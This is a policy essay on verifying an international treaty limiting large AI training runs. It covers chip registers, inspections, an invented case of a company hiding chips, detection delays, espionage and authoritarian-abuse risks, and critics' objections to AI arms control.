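A verifier can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, which would settle many cases, and then starting a focused investigation, with more random checks and more interviews at the suspect company. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it re-counts all the material at a nuclear plant. A re-count is slow and expensive, which gives an honest operator a reason to keep tidy records. If doubts remain, inspectors could ask to see more sensitive information, then demand that the operator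 switch off some chips while they investigate. Partial penalties would discourage a state from committing many small violations that each look ambiguous.

In the invented case, the missing chips would be enough to justify questions and a full count, and the technician's report would justify entering the warehouse. The verifier would also have to find out whether the company acted alone. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government should be able to spot these violations sooner than foreigners can, so its silence would suggest that it was involved.

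No calculation can determine how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk, not scientific calculations. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

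Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is hopeless. Daley recommends that before they negotiate, both countries test the methods together against forms of cheating agreed in advance. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. Joint tests of chip records and power meters could start much sooner and would replace some of the guesses in calculations like those above.

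### Detection after the model is finished

Finding a training run after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. The invented case has this problem, assuming the 10,000 chips start work on the day they reach the warehouse and the inspectors respond fairly quickly.

| Day | Event | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The run passes the limit in MIRI's draft | 10^24 |
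| 90 | The company updates its register | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 100 | Inspectors find that chips are missing | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 130 | Analysts notice the chillers | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 150 | The technician reports | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| 160 | Inspectors enter the warehouse | 5.5 × 10^25 |

By the time inspectors enter, the run is 55 times over the limit.

More frequent checks would help. Baker and colleagues note that parties could submit and verify declarations every few days instead of every few months, with costs rising roughly in proportion. Beyond a certain frequency, extra checks would add little, because governments need days to decide what to do. Checking 50 serial numbers a week would be cheap and would probably have exposed the gap in this case within seven days. The verifier might have even more time if the chips disappeared before the warehouse was ready, though a careful violator would move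 them last.

Surprise visits are too slow for the largest declared sites. MIRI's draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of an international airport, but 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in seven hours. The draft therefore also requires continuous monitoring at every declared site.

The best protection against late detection is to set the legal limit well below the level at which models become dangerous. If that level were 10^26 operations and the limit 10^24, the inspectors in the invented case would have arrived more than four months before training reached the dangerous level. MIRI chose a low limit partly to leave such a margin, although nobody knows where the dangerous level is. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. A hundredfold margin would disappear in about four years at the current pace, or in about 11 at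 the slower pace that Rahman assumes under a strict treaty.

A country could also openly abandon the agreement and start training on its declared chips. MIRI concedes that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, because rebuilding might take a decade or more. Its proposal keeps them so that people can go on using existing models, and relies instead on deterrence, with threats ranging from sanctions to the destruction of data centres. Those threats are credible only if leaders fear advanced AI more than they fear a war over it.

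### Military secrets

Checks on whether a state is complying can also help a rival plan for war. Daley points out that one data centre may serve businesses, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector who learns how its chips are connected and used may also learn how quickly the state could mobilise computing power in a crisis and where the bottlenecks are. Better AI increases this risk, because a rival can store data that looks harmless and extract more from it years later.

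Daley fears that this could set off a vicious circle. A state that is afraid of spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other side then demands more access, which makes the first state more afraid. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Tests that reveal only whether an operator has complied are the most promising way to verify an agreement without leaking other information, and Baker et al. and Harack et al. both build on them. Daley adds that the inspected state should be able to check what each monitoring channel collected and what happened to the data. So far, researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in only six narrow tasks, not in a whole system facing a hostile state.

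The proposal in AI Frontiers disagrees, arguing that inspectors would learn little that spies cannot already steal. This is unconvincing because a spy may obtain parts of a company's code, but these inspectors could read all of it, every day, with permission. The proposal compares them with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors did not read the warheads' designs. Companies might still give inspectors full access in an emergency, if both governments had come to fear AI more than each other, but this is harder to imagine as an ordinary arrangement.

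Custody records are much less sensitive, since they mainly show how many chips a state has and where they are. A rival could use the locations to choose targets for an attack, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. A chip register is therefore a sensible place to begin, and it would make later inspections more precise.

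### Abuse of monitoring powers

A government could turn the same system against its own people. MIRI's draft would gather most AI chips in monitored facilities, possibly with a way to switch them off remotely. It would also track where certain researchers work and forbid some kinds of research. MIRI acknowledges that this could help an authoritarian government, but argues that uncontrolled development is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and fairly near, and even they have reason to want the system's powers kept narrow.

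Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards. The main one, apart from joint approval for switching chips off, is to monitor only computing that uses thousands of AI chips.

That limit conflicts with MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 cards would exceed MIRI's threshold. Few people own that many, but to rule out such collections, inspectors would need to monitor sales of ordinary consumer goods. A stricter limit on training thus requires more surveillance of people who don't intend to break it, and governments should weigh this against the extra safety.

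### Whether AI suits arms control at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can help a lawyer or a hacker, and an inventory would look the same either way. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold the United States to its promises. Instead, they want the United States to advance as fast as possible and deny China chips, tools and talent.

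The point about inventories is a good argument against treaties on how people use AI. Harack and colleagues similarly expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort. The inventory argument is weaker against limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict controls on chips, including those already in circulation. To enforce these controls, officials would have to know where the chips are, which takes much the same custody records and inspections as a treaty.

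Denying China chips slows Chinese developers, but it doesn't help Washington find out what they are training. Z.ai has reportedly built a data centre with only domestic chips, which suggests that denying chips will also work less well over time.

The expectation of cheating is a reason to verify, but those who expect it are right that the two countries would not be equally open to scrutiny. American companies announce their data centres, counties publish the permits, and employees can talk to reporters. China would learn a great deal about American compliance without any treaty, whereas the United States would depend much more on what the treaty let it inspect. Equal rules on paper would therefore leave China better informed, so American negotiators should put most of their effort into access to Chinese chip factories and regular meetings with Chinese staff.

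A harder problem is that none of the four designs can make a government act on what it learns. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing, so better evidence would not have helped.

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which each country would give notice of large training runs and let the other monitor them, without any limit on their size. States would have less to gain from cheating, and cheating discovered late would do less damage. But the agreement would appeal only to governments that expect the race to stay close. A government that believed a short lead could become permanent would have little reason to announce its next run.
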